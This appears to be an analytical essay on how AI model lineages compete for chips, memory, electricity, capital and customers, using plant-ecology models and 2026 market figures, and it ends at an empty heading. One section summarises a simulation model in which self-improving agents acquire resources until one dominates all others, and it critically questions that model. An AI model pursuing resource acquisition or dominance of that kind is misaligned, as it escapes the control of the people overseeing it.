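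A tall plant intercepts light before it can reach a shorter one. Suppose a tree needs 30 units of light to maintain itself and a seedling needs 15. If 100 units arrive and the tree's crown intercepts 90, the seedling gets 10 and dies, even though it needs only half as much as the tree.

If the two plants competed for a nutrient in well-mixed soil instead of light, with their requirements unchanged, the seedling would win because it would have the lower R*. A plant that draws down a nutrient in mixed soil reduces its own supply as well as its competitor's, whereas a tall plant gets full light and shades the plants below it.

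Ecologists describe this kind of advantage by making each plant's share of a resource proportional to its size raised to a power, θ (theta). A plant twice as large as its neighbour gets twice as much when θ is 1 and four times as much when θ is 2. Competition for soil nutrients seems to have a θ fairly close to 1, while competition for light has a θ above 1. The R* theory assumes that large plants have no disproportionate advantage. CSR theory, its main rival in plant ecology, assumes that they do and predicts that plants that grow fast and become large will win.

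In theory, plants should put resources into wood and height, at the expense of leaves or seeds, only where tall plants can shade short ones. For an AI company, the counterpart of wood would be data centres and long contracts for chips. These help the company get compute before its rivals do, but they don't reduce the compute that a task requires.

Unlike a tree that blocks light it could not have sold, a chip owner gives up income by keeping chips from the highest bidder. In the first view's example, where customers pay $2 a task, the operators of lineages A and B can pay at most $3.60 and $5.00 for a chip-hour. An owner who reserves chips for A earns $3.60 an hour from each, before paying for the chip itself, but could have rented it to B's operators for up to $5.00. If each chip runs for 8,000 hours a year, favouring A costs the owner up to $11,200 per chip per year.

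The chip owner may actually give up much less if one company controls every copy of B, because that company needs to offer only slightly more than $3.60, and refusing such an offer costs the chip owner almost nothing. Refusing may even be profitable, because B's owner would have used the extra income to train a stronger rival. Reserving compute is therefore cheapest when a single company owns the excluded lineage, which is also when the chip owner has the most to fear from that lineage.

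B's owner can respond by buying its own chips. Suppose that a chip costs $40,000 to buy and $3.00 an hour to keep in service, including electricity and eventual replacement, and that both owners spend everything left over on more chips:

| | A's owner | B's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per chip-hour after other costs | $3.60 | $5.00 |
| Surplus per chip-hour | $0.60 | $2.00 |
| Surplus per chip per year | $4,800 | $16,000 |
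| Growth in number of chips per year | 12% | 40% |

If A's owner starts with ten times as many chips, B's owner catches up in a little over ten years. To keep pace, A's owner would have to add $11,200 per chip each year from some other business, which is also what it gives up by not renting to B at B's highest bid. The subsidy must grow with the number of chips, so a rich owner can sustain it longer, but not necessarily forever.

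Ten years is a long time in AI, but the price of tasks could settle the contest sooner. As the two owners add chips, they complete more tasks and may have to charge less for them. At $1.70 a task, A's owner just covers the cost of its chips and stops growing, while B's owner still makes $1.00 per chip-hour and can expand by 20 percent a year. B's owner doesn't stop until the price reaches $1.40, at which A's owner loses $0.60 per chip-hour. Reserving chips ended the contest over compute, but the two lineages still compete for customers, and there the one with lower costs displaces the other. (If chips cost less than $1.50 an hour to keep in service, the lineage with lower costs would be A.)

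This reply fails if B's owner can't obtain chips at all, for instance because chipmakers have promised their entire output to established companies. In that case, B's low costs don't help it. The reply also fails if A's owner can use its early lead to train better models before B's owner catches up.

### When capability wins more resources

Langley, writing as ninjahawk, modeled that last possibility in *Godlike Causal Eventuality* (2026). The model combines older ideas about self-improving AI with competitive exclusion, and Langley concludes that one agent will eventually dominate all the others. Langley says that "None of it is peer reviewed" and that the results come from simulations, not proofs.

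Each agent has a capability, S, and its share of the available resources depends on its capability raised to a power α:

share of agent i = Sᵢ^α ÷ (S₁^α + S₂^α + …)

This has the same form as the ecologists' rule for plants of different sizes, with capability in place of size and α in place of θ. What happens next depends on how resources turn into further capability. In the simplest case, each agent's capability increases by an amount proportional to its share. Dividing that amount by the agent's present capability gives its percentage growth, which is proportional to

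Sᵢ^(α − 1) ÷ (S₁^α + S₂^α + …)

The denominator is the same for every agent, so only the numerator can make one grow faster than another. When α is above 1, the numerator is larger for the more capable agent, and its lead widens. When α is 1, the numerator is 1 for every agent, and the lead stays the same. When α is below 1, the less capable agent grows by a higher percentage, and the lead shrinks.

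For example, let the leader have a capability of 2 and the follower 1, and let the two of them gain 0.3 in total:

| α | Leader's share | Leader's growth | Follower's growth | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 8.8% | 12.4% | 1.94 |
| 1 | 67% | 10% | 10% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 80% | 12% | 6% | 2.11 |

"Lead" here means the ratio between the two. Even when α is 0.5, the leader gains more than the follower in absolute terms.

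Langley's own growth equation is less forgiving, because capability also helps to produce more capability directly:

dS/dt = S^(1 − β)

A β above zero means diminishing returns, a β of zero means ordinary exponential growth, and a β below zero means growth that keeps accelerating. If an agent's share of resources multiplies this growth, its percentage growth is proportional to S^(α − β), and a lead widens whenever α is greater than β. The table above shows the case where β is 1. With ordinary exponential growth, any α above zero makes a lead widen.

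Langley also assumes that β turns negative once an agent's capability passes a certain threshold, and the results depend mostly on this assumption. In two runs with the same starting conditions, the leader was 1.55 times as capable as its rival in the run where no agent crossed the threshold, and more than 19 million times as capable at the same point in the run where the leader crossed it. Random noise often changed which agent won, but one agent always came to dominate.

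Cooperation didn't prevent this either. In one run, eight agents pooled their efforts against a ninth and together received 88 percent of the resources. Each had only about 11 percent for itself, while the ninth had 12 percent and crossed the threshold first. A true merger would have avoided the problem, as Langley notes, but it would also have left a single dominant agent. But when new agents arrived at an average rate of one per unit of time, the established leader survived in only 48 percent of trials.

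In the run most relevant to the second view, the agents shared no resources. The leader still became about 1,100 times as capable as the other, and Langley infers that separate niches do not protect weaker agents. But the weaker agent kept its entire resource supply, so it fell far behind without being excluded. A lineage that can still pay for its chips persists, however much more capable another becomes. Separate niches would fail to protect it only if the leader then used its abilities to invade its niche.

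The threshold is also open to doubt. In Langley's equation, a negative β makes capability infinite in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, because the time for each round of self-improvement must shrink rapidly towards zero. Without that, growth could still be faster than exponential, so a leader might pull away quickly, but not in the way the equation describes.

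Langley does not measure α. The link between capability and resources comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that capable systems will tend to acquire resources because resources are useful for almost any goal. That is a reason to think α is above zero, but it doesn't show whether α is above 1. In the simulations, α mainly affected the speed of the process. By Langley's fitted formula, doubling α cuts about 19 percent off the time it takes one agent to become ten times as capable as the rest.

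Estimating α from real companies would require a scale for capability, and the estimate would depend on the scale chosen. If one lineage scores twice as high as another and attracts four times the investment, α is 2. If the same test reported the square of each score, the first lineage would appear four times as capable and α would be 1. Changing the scale would also change the growth equation, so α is of little use for predicting who will win unless the growth equation has been measured on the same scale.

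Cost is missing from Langley's equations, since agents receive resources without paying for them. A simple way to include it is to let some lineages get more growth than others from the same share, as they would if their tasks cost less and left more money for chips and training. In the simplest case, where capability grows by an amount proportional to share, the importance of this efficiency depends on α:

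- When α is 1, the more efficient lineage gains on the other from any starting point.
- When α is 2, a follower with half the leader's capability must be more than twice as efficient to catch up.
- When α is 0.5, a lineage that is twice as efficient ends up four times as capable, and the other keeps growing behind it.

Investors can cover a capable lineage's losses for years in the hope of later profits. Their money makes α larger for as long as they expect the lineage to earn it back. If a cheaper rival takes its customers before then, the lineage may lose its investors too.

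## Whether compute, energy or capital is the limit

Investors' money helps a lineage only if it can buy something the lineage lacks. If chipmakers are sold out for years, or a finished data centre has no electricity, more money mostly raises prices. Which lineage the R* rule favours also depends on which input is scarce, as the invented lineages A and B showed, so forecasters have to identify the scarce input first.

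Ecologists identify a limiting resource by adding one input alone and seeing whether the population grows, as in the experiment at Braunton Burrows. The same test for AI would be to add chips while keeping electricity, money and customers the same, see whether AI systems complete more work, and then repeat the trial for each of the other inputs.

Some events of 2026 came close to that experiment, which nobody can run on a whole industry. New export rules freed chips in Asia, buyers doubled their spending on memory in six months, and the governor of Texas stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid. Prices are a second clue. In the example with compute and human oversight, the price of an input fell to zero when the lineages left some of it idle. If an input's price stays far above the cost of providing it, buyers probably want more of it.

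### Chips, and the memory they need

Rents for Nvidia's AI chips rose through most of 2026. The B300 rented for $4.55 an hour in late November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to figures from Liquid Compute, a start-up building a compute exchange, in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's finding that rents had risen since January by 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year, which suggests that newer chips were hard to get.

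The level of chip rents is less certain than their direction. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $10.85 an hour for the B300, about 50% more than Liquid Compute's figure for about the same time. S&P Global Energy, which has begun to assess chip rents daily as it does oil and gas prices, notes that rents vary with the provider, the type of service and the contract.

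The export rules came closest to a test of adding chips alone. In November the US government said that shipments of advanced chips to four countries in South-east Asia would need its permission, and announced a coming clampdown on data centres that give Chinese firms remote access to restricted hardware. Data centres in Asia that had counted on Chinese customers began offering their capacity to Americans, and Liquid Compute's price for the B300 fell 7 percent, to $7.19. If American buyers had already had all the compute they could use, the price should have fallen much further, towards the cost of keeping a chip running. The test is incomplete because the amount of compute that moved to new buyers is unknown. The rules also added no chips to the world's supply, so other lineages could gain only the chip-hours that Chinese lineages lost.

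Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, grew as it obtained more computing capacity. It spent nearly $9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, about four times as much as a year earlier, and another $5 billion in the third quarter, according to BOL News' *Anthropic IPO*. Its revenue was about $16.3 billion in the first half and $16.96 billion in the third quarter. This is consistent with compute limiting growth but does not establish it, because a company that is growing for other reasons also rents more chips. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from about $1.80 to $3.40 between the two periods, so extra spending on chips cannot explain most of the revenue growth. Better models, customers who pay more, or fuller use of the same machines may explain the rest.

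Some rents have also fallen. SpaceX, which now rents out AI chips, cut its price for small, short-term clusters of B200 and B300 chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). The article also cites analysts at New Street Research, who thought SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices closer to those that large ones already paid. *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the market had split, with rents rising for large clusters with the fast connections that training requires and falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips.

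Musk is selling the chips, so his account needs independent support. If he is right, large and small clusters are partly separate resources, and a lineage that can run on small clusters has a supply that is less useful to its rivals. The companies with the largest models would still need large clusters to train them and small ones to run copies.

A shortage of memory is the main reason chipmakers cannot quickly make more AI chips. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, a fast form of the DRAM that computers use as working memory. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) reports that three companies make about 90 percent of the world's DRAM, and that AI data centres will take roughly 70 percent of that year's supply. High-bandwidth memory and ordinary DRAM use the same factory capacity, so until the manufacturers build new factories, they can make more memory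 for AI only by making less for phones and laptops.

Those factories will take years. Capacity should grow by 50 percent between 2026 and 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*, and the chief financial officer of SK Hynix, one of the three makers, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory firm, said that "even money can't buy goods" and that the worst of the shortage would last until mid-2027 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

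Sellers benefit when buyers fear a shortage, and reports disagree about how much DRAM is left to buy. Hindustan Times says that SK Hynix has sold all its DRAM through 2029. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* says that the company's long-term agreements cover more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028, which could leave a substantial amount for a newcomer.

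Rents for the H200 and the H100 are some evidence that renters, too, are paying for memory. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, and its rent rose far more. Expensive memory would favour lineages that need little of it per task, even if they need more processing.

### Electricity is a small part of the bill

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts a B200's power draw at about one kilowatt. Cooling and other overheads typically raise a data centre's power use to 1.2 to 1.5 times that of its computers. At the upper end, running a B200 for an hour takes 1.5 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 15 cents, or 1.6 percent of the $9.52 that EconoTimes gives as the B200's hourly rent in late November. The rest of the server also uses electricity, but doubling the total would raise it to only 3.2 percent of the rent.

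The share depends on the rent as well as on the price of electricity. Each row below uses the same 1.5 kilowatt-hours.

| Rent per chip-hour | Electricity at 5 cents | At 10 cents | At 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.52 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| $5.00 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| $2.74 | 2.7% | 5.5% | 10.9% |

The bottom row uses the October rent of the H100 and overstates electricity's share of that rent, because an H100 draws less power than a B200. Electricity is therefore a few percent of what a renter pays for a new chip, and it could approach a tenth only for an older chip in a place with expensive power. Part of today's rent is profit that owners earn because chips are scarce. If rents fell towards the cost of building and running the machines, electricity's share would rise.

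Electricity is a small share of the cost of each chip-hour, but a larger model uses more chip-hours, so its electricity bill can still be large. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models a developer choosing how capable to make its AI. The choice depends on whether the market value of capability grows as fast as the energy needed to achieve it. If doubling capability takes four times the energy and customers will pay at least four times as much for it, the developer pushes towards the frontier even when its electricity is expensive, but if they will pay only three times as much, energy costs hold it back. Competition makes developers more sensitive to energy costs because it reduces their margins.

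An input can limit growth even when it is cheap or needed only in small amounts. *Asterionella* takes up far more silicate than phosphate, yet a lack of phosphate can stop it from growing. Even an expensive chip does nothing without electricity. If a B200 is idle only because it lacks power, its owner could rent it out for $9.52 an hour by buying another 1.5 kilowatt-hours for each hour. The owner would gain by paying up to $6.35 per kilowatt-hour, more than 60 times the price in the calculation above.

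That helps explain why AI companies buy generators. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had made a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify the report.

### The queue for the grid, and the Texas pause

Gui and Dai write that the AI boom has made electricity a binding constraint on innovation. Sharma concludes that physical capacity is not the limit, since data centres used only about 0.24 percent of the world's energy in 2024. Both can be right, because a particular data centre may be unable to get power delivered to its site even when the world has plenty of energy.

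At the end of 2024, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had pending requests for 63 gigawatts from large new customers. By June 2026 such requests totalled 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met, and about 90 percent of that was for data centres, according to McEntush (2026), in *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait*.

Much of this demand does not exist. McEntush, writing for Andreessen Horowitz, says that developers routinely apply for several sites at once and that many have no customer. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) quotes Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, as saying that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Researchers at S&P estimate that the world will need a little over 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 to house the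 AI servers that manufacturers are expected to ship. The data centres in the Texas queue alone would add about seven times that.

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused new data-centre connections until ERCOT had audited the projects, and in September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for them. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports a warning from the research firm BNEF that the pause could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data-centre load and cost projects up to $15 billion. The regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November, before ERCOT had published any findings. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December. The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised her own moratorium after she takes office in January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

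The pause was too short to test whether power limits AI, although it removed one input and left the others in place. A project that lost about eight weeks of permit reviews in 2026 would not have been running any model that year anyway, and work continued on campuses already under construction. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at its Abilene site. Developers could also avoid the grid. Kern finds that the projects that get built tend to have a customer and their own source of power, such as the plant Chevron is building for Microsoft with no grid connection.

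Memory appears to be the tighter limit across the industry at the end of 2026. Chipmakers are buying it at record prices and paying for it years ahead, which they would have less reason to do if the industry had more chips than it could power. Power is the tighter limit for developers who have chips on order but no power connection. High rents for chips do not show whether power has replaced chips as the constraint, because the rent includes electricity and a shortage of either would raise it. Power could become the general limit if the new memory factories open before enough power plants and transmission lines are built.

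### When low energy per task decides the winner

A power shortage and a chip shortage can favour different lineages only if the lineages draw different amounts of power per chip-hour. The following figures are invented and reuse lineages A and B. Customers pay $2 a task for either one.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours per task | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Power per chip, including cooling | 1 kilowatt | 2 kilowatts |
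| Electricity per task | 0.5 kilowatt-hours | 0.6 kilowatt-hours |
| Other costs per task | $0.20 | $0.50 |

With unlimited electricity at 10 cents, A pays 5 cents per task for it and B pays 6. This one-cent difference matters only if the two are otherwise almost equal. When chips are scarce, B outbids A because it can pay $4.80 for a chip-hour and A can pay only $3.50.

Now suppose that chips are plentiful at $1 an hour, but the site can draw no more power. After paying for chips and other costs, A has $1.30 left from each task and B has $1.20. A can therefore pay up to $2.60 for a kilowatt-hour and B only $2.00, so A takes the site. Low energy use per task helps A do this, but a lineage that used more electricity per task could outbid A if its work paid much better.

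If both chips and power are scarce, the two-resource result applies and both lineages can persist. In this example, both persist when the site has between one and two kilowatts per chip. With 100 chips and 150 kilowatts, A would complete 100 tasks an hour and B about 167. A chip-hour would cost $2.20 and a kilowatt-hour $1.40.

That room for two lineages could disappear if B's owner moved to chips that draw one kilowatt, because B would then need only 0.3 kilowatt-hours per task and would outbid A for power as well as for chips. For both lineages to last, the difference in their energy use has to come from something an owner can't easily change, such as hardware that only one company can obtain. Real chips differ enough for this to matter. The R200, Nvidia's successor to the B200, draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. Sharma notes that a single R200 does not do strictly more calculations per unit of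 energy, although Nvidia claims gains for whole racks.

### More money does not make more chips this year

Buyers spent far more on memory during 2026, but nearly all of the additional money went into higher prices. DRAM makers' revenue roughly doubled in six months, from $97 billion in the first quarter to just under $200 billion in the third, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Shipments rose only about 4 percent in the third quarter. Even if they had risen as much in the second, the quantity of memory would have grown by about 8 percent over the six months.

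Companies are still raising large sums. Meta has sought up to $95 billion from shareholders, and SpaceX has arranged to lease $40 billion of chips and servers through the investment firm Apollo, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). IT之家 reports that SpaceX expects to spend $390 billion on compute in 2027.

Anthropic's accounts are the most detailed recent evidence on whether an AI developer is short of money. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but about $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge, because its convertible notes became more expensive on paper as the company's value rose. Its operating loss in the same period was about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. Anthropic therefore nearly covered its operating costs and needed outside money mainly to expand.

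Anthropic raised that money easily. In November investors bought $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had first proposed, and business partners bought another $26 billion. Some of the proceeds went to existing shareholders, but Anthropic expected to receive about $84.6 billion even before it enlarged the offering. Its commitments for compute and infrastructure total $900.9 billion, much of it spread over the years to 2045, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. The share sale alone would pay for that year's commitments, so Anthropic's growth that year probably depends more on how quickly its suppliers deliver than on investors.

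The suppliers need investors too, and if they run short of capital, an AI developer can run short of compute. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company's partners borrow to build data centres and buy chips, and that tighter credit could delay or reduce the compute they have promised. Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss* (2026) describes concern that higher interest rates could make that borrowing more expensive.

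Capital can limit each company without limiting the industry, because when the quantity of memory is nearly fixed, a company that raises more money gets more chips only by leaving fewer for others. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that chip rents in India have risen 20 to 70 percent over the past year, pushing growing start-ups into three-year contracts. Memory makers now ask customers to prepay 25 to 30 percent of the purchase cost or to share the cost of a new factory.

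### How capital differs from a nutrient

Capital differs from the phosphate in a chemostat, which a pump delivers at the same rate whether the algae are thriving or dying. Investors supply money according to the profit they expect, so the supply depends on how the lineages are doing and on what people believe about their future. A lineage can receive capital years before it earns anything, or lose it while its customers are still content. Capital also contributes to work only indirectly, by buying the chips, electricity and labour that do it.

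The third view's example chip shows how investors affect competition in the long run. The chip costs $40,000 to buy and $3.00 an hour to keep in service, and runs for 8,000 hours a year. Suppose investors will pay for new chips as long as they expect each one to earn at least 15 percent of its price a year. They will keep adding chips until the rent falls to $3.75 an hour, when each chip earns $6,000 a year. If interest rates rise and investors want 25 percent, they will stop sooner, at $4.25.

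The required return therefore sets the minimum rent that lineages must pay for owners to keep adding chips. This resembles the loss rate in the R* formula, where higher losses raise the level of resource that every species needs. At $2 a task, A's highest bid of $3.60 is below the minimum in both cases, while B's $5.00 meets it. A lineage that could bid at most $4.00 would survive only with the more patient investors.

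Investors pay for a chip factory well before it produces chips, so they have to guess what rents will be when it opens. SK Hynix, for example, is building a $13 billion plant that will not start production until 2030. Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that the present shortage could lead to overcapacity. If it does, rents could fall below $3.75 for years, because owners of existing chips gain from renting them out at any price above the cost of running them.

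### Which limit acts first

Which limit matters most depends partly on the time span, because some supplies take longer to expand than others. Within a month, a company can run only the chips already installed. Over one to four years, growth depends on memory factories, power plants and grid connections. Over longer periods, investors can pay for more of all of these, so growth depends on whether AI earns enough to attract their investment.

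Several limits can also lie close together. Suppose an operator has enough memory for 100,000 chips, enough power for 110,000 and enough money for 120,000. Adding power or money alone doesn't let it run more chips. Adding memory for another 20,000 chips raises the number running by only 10,000, because power then runs out. The one-input test identifies memory as the limit but doesn't show how close the next limit is. The operator would have to add inputs in pairs to find that out.

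Different companies also face different limits at the same time. An Indian start-up may lack money while a Texan developer lacks a grid connection and Anthropic waits for its suppliers. An industry-wide average can hide these differences. They matter for survival because two lineages limited by different inputs compete less with each other than two limited by the same one.

Customer demand is a fourth possible limit. If it were the main limit now, additional chips would sit idle and rents would fall towards the cost of keeping existing chips running. Chips rent for several dollars an hour and use perhaps 15 to 30 cents of electricity in that time, which suggests that this has not happened. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October, to $81 billion.

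There are a few contrary signs. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reported that Anthropic might not renew its lease of about 50,000 H200 chips from SpaceX, although Musk says Anthropic wants more compute from him. SpaceX has been offering those chips to others at about $5 an hour. Renting them out at that price would show that customers will still pay well above the running cost for even this older model. If nobody rented them until the price fell below $1, a lack of customers would be the more likely limit, at least for work that suits an H200.

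### How many lineages each limit leaves room for

The number of lineages that survive depends on how many of compute, energy and capital are scarce, and on whether every lineage can buy them on the same terms.

| What is scarce | Which lineage lasts | Room for lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours only | The one with the highest break-even bid | One in each separate market for chips |
| Power only | The one that earns most per kilowatt-hour after other costs | One in each area that cannot import more power |
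| Chips and power | Those best suited to the local proportion of the two | Up to two, if their hardware differs enough |
| Customers only | The cheapest for the work they want | One for each kind of work, or fewer if one lineage is best at several |

Capital does not fit easily into another row. If investors will fund any lineage that offers the usual return, money has a fixed price and does not allow an additional lineage to persist, just as unlimited oversight at a fixed price did not in the second view's example. If capital is scarce, it can act as a separate resource, because lineages differ in how much they need before they earn anything. Scarce capital favors lineages that are cheap to train, while plentiful capital favors those that are expensive to train but cheap to run. Investors may also fund several rivals at a loss because they don't know which will win, and all of those lineages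 persist until the funding stops.

The export rules could also preserve lineages in another way. Liquid Compute's chief executive says that market participants now assume Chinese firms will no longer be able to use Nvidia's chips in foreign data centres. If that happens, Chinese lineages will have to rely more on other hardware, which would effectively be a separate habitat. A lineage that would be outbid for Nvidia's chips in an open auction could survive there.

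The R* rule also applies only if a shortage lasts long enough for the losers to disappear. AI developers replace their models much faster than manufacturers build memory factories. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If memory stays scarce until 2028 or 2030, many successive models will compete under the same shortage, and developers will have reason to make each one earn more from the memory it uses. If a glut follows, earning more from the same memory will matter less, and a lineage with higher compute needs but lower costs elsewhere could take the customers, if someone has kept funding the training of its successors until then.

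## Whether AI lineages can be ranked by one cost per unit of work

Comparing lineages by cost requires a unit of work that means the same thing for all of them. The invented lineages A and B had such a unit because both did the same task equally well and never failed. Real developers mostly charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word or part of a word. But buyers want finished tasks, and models differ in how many tokens they use to finish one.

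Prices are also only a rough guide to what the work costs a lineage's owner. A developer may charge far more than the model costs to run, or sell at a loss to gain customers. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, expect prices to be closer to costs for models with public weights, which face more competition.

### Why the price of a token is a poor guide

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, costs $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. That is less than its predecessor, Opus 5, but a buyer can't tell from the list price how much less a task will cost, because models may need different numbers of tokens for the same task. If a new model's tokens cost 20 percent less, the task costs 40 percent less when the model needs a quarter fewer tokens, and the same as before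 when it needs a quarter more.

Even a single model has several token prices. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the spending of coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, a model with public weights. At the lowest thinking-effort setting, 90 percent of the tokens were cached input, which is text the provider had already processed and stored, but they accounted for only 27 percent of the bill. Output tokens, which the agents wrote, were under 4 percent of the total but 54 percent of the bill. These shares imply that an output token cost about five times as much as a fresh input token and 50 times as much as a cached one.

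Suppose two hypothetical models, P and Q, are both priced at those rates. For each task, P reads 100,000 tokens and writes 2,000, while Q reads 20,000 and writes 10,000. P costs about 1.6 times as much as Q if none of the input is cached, but Q costs 2.6 times as much as P if all of it is. The order switches when an output token costs ten times as much as an input token. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) similarly proves that which of two tasks costs more can depend on the ratio of the two prices.

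### Counting the failures

Cost per completed task is a better measure because it includes failed attempts and the damage they do:

cost per completed task = (price per attempt + (1 − success rate) × cost of a failure) ÷ success rate

A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts, on average, for each completed task. The buyer pays for both attempts and bears the consequences of the failed one, such as the time spent finding and undoing a mistake.

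For example, one model might cost $0.10 per attempt and succeed 50 percent of the time, while another might cost $0.50 per attempt and succeed 95 percent of the time.

| Cost of a failure | Cost per completed task, $0.10 model | Cost per completed task, $0.50 model |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.53 |
| $0.34 | $0.54 | $0.54 |
| $1.00 | $1.20 | $0.58 |

The $0.10 model is cheaper for work in which mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting titles for an article, but the $0.50 model is cheaper once a failure costs more than about 34 cents. Each lineage could therefore be the cheapest for different customers, and a market with both kinds of customer can support both lineages, as in the second view.

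The cost of checking can also reverse the ranking. The formula leaves out the cost of finding out which attempts failed, and somebody may have to inspect every attempt to do that. The $0.10 model then needs two inspections per completed task, and the $0.50 model needs only slightly more than one. Even if a failure costs 10 cents, the $0.50 model is cheaper when an inspection costs more than about 24 cents.

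The buyer might also have a person finish a failed task instead of running the model again. The cost per task is then the price of one attempt plus the failure rate times the person's fee. The $0.50 model is cheaper per task if that fee is more than about 89 cents.

Another assumption is that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Suppose instead that the $0.10 model always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other model has a 95 percent chance of success on any task. Retrying the cheap model on a task it has failed is useless. If each failure costs an additional $0.10, the best plan is to try the cheap model once on each task and use the expensive one for the tasks it fails. This costs about $0.42 per completed task, compared with $0.53 for using the expensive model alone, so even a customer with only one kind of work would pay for both lineages.

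If a model can never do a task, its cost per completed task has no finite value. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, notes the same limit in a related measure, the minimum spending an agent needs to reach a fixed score. An agent that never reaches the score cannot be ranked by this measure, however low its price.

The success rate depends on the buyer as well as the model. In one of the five coding tasks in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, an agent given the original report of a software fault fixed the fault 47 percent of the time at low thinking effort and 99 percent of the time at high effort. When the experimenters rewrote the report in ten more structured ways, the agent succeeded almost every time. This task was an extreme case, since the agent solved most of the others nearly every time anyway. Still, a lineage could look twice as expensive in one office as in another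 if people in the first office write worse instructions.

### How quickly the cheapest model changes

Most research on AI prices tracks how they fall over time. A fall that affects every lineage equally doesn't change their ranking, but this research gives some idea of how long a lineage stays cheapest.

The research institute Epoch AI used six benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, to find the cheapest model at each date that could match an earlier model's score. The price per million tokens for a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year.

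The data behind that last figure include tokens from five developers, each of which was the cheapest in turn. OpenAI had the lowest price from March 2023, Mistral from 26 February 2024, Anthropic from a week later, Google from May and Microsoft from December. Over that period, the lowest price fell from $37.50 per million tokens to $0.12. A developer that is cheapest so briefly has little time to drive out the others.

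Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which accounts for models that use many cheap tokens. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price available for them between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models with the best combinations of price and performance, they found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year in science, mathematics and software engineering. The software figure is very uncertain, and the cost there may not have fallen at all.

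They also found that the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends can occur together. In their example, the price of a given amount of computation falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, so the best score costs ten times as much.

Different models were cheapest at different levels of performance. On the science questions, models with public weights were mostly the best choice for buyers with small or medium budgets, while proprietary models had most of the highest scores. The lineage that is cheapest for easy work may therefore be more expensive than others for hard work, or unable to do it.

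The philosopher Toby Ord notes that over seven years AI models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens per task grew about 100,000-fold, so the cost of the best performance may have grown exponentially despite large gains in efficiency. This would be less of a problem if the tasks were growing too. If the tasks that agents can complete become three times longer each year and the cost of completing them also triples, each hour of human work that the agents replace costs the same as before.

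Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found no upward trend in this relative cost. On tasks near the length at which each model succeeds half the time, the model's cost stayed well below a person's. The comparison covers only tasks that the models completed. At a 50 percent success rate, including the failed attempts would roughly double the models' cost.

### Why the studies disagree

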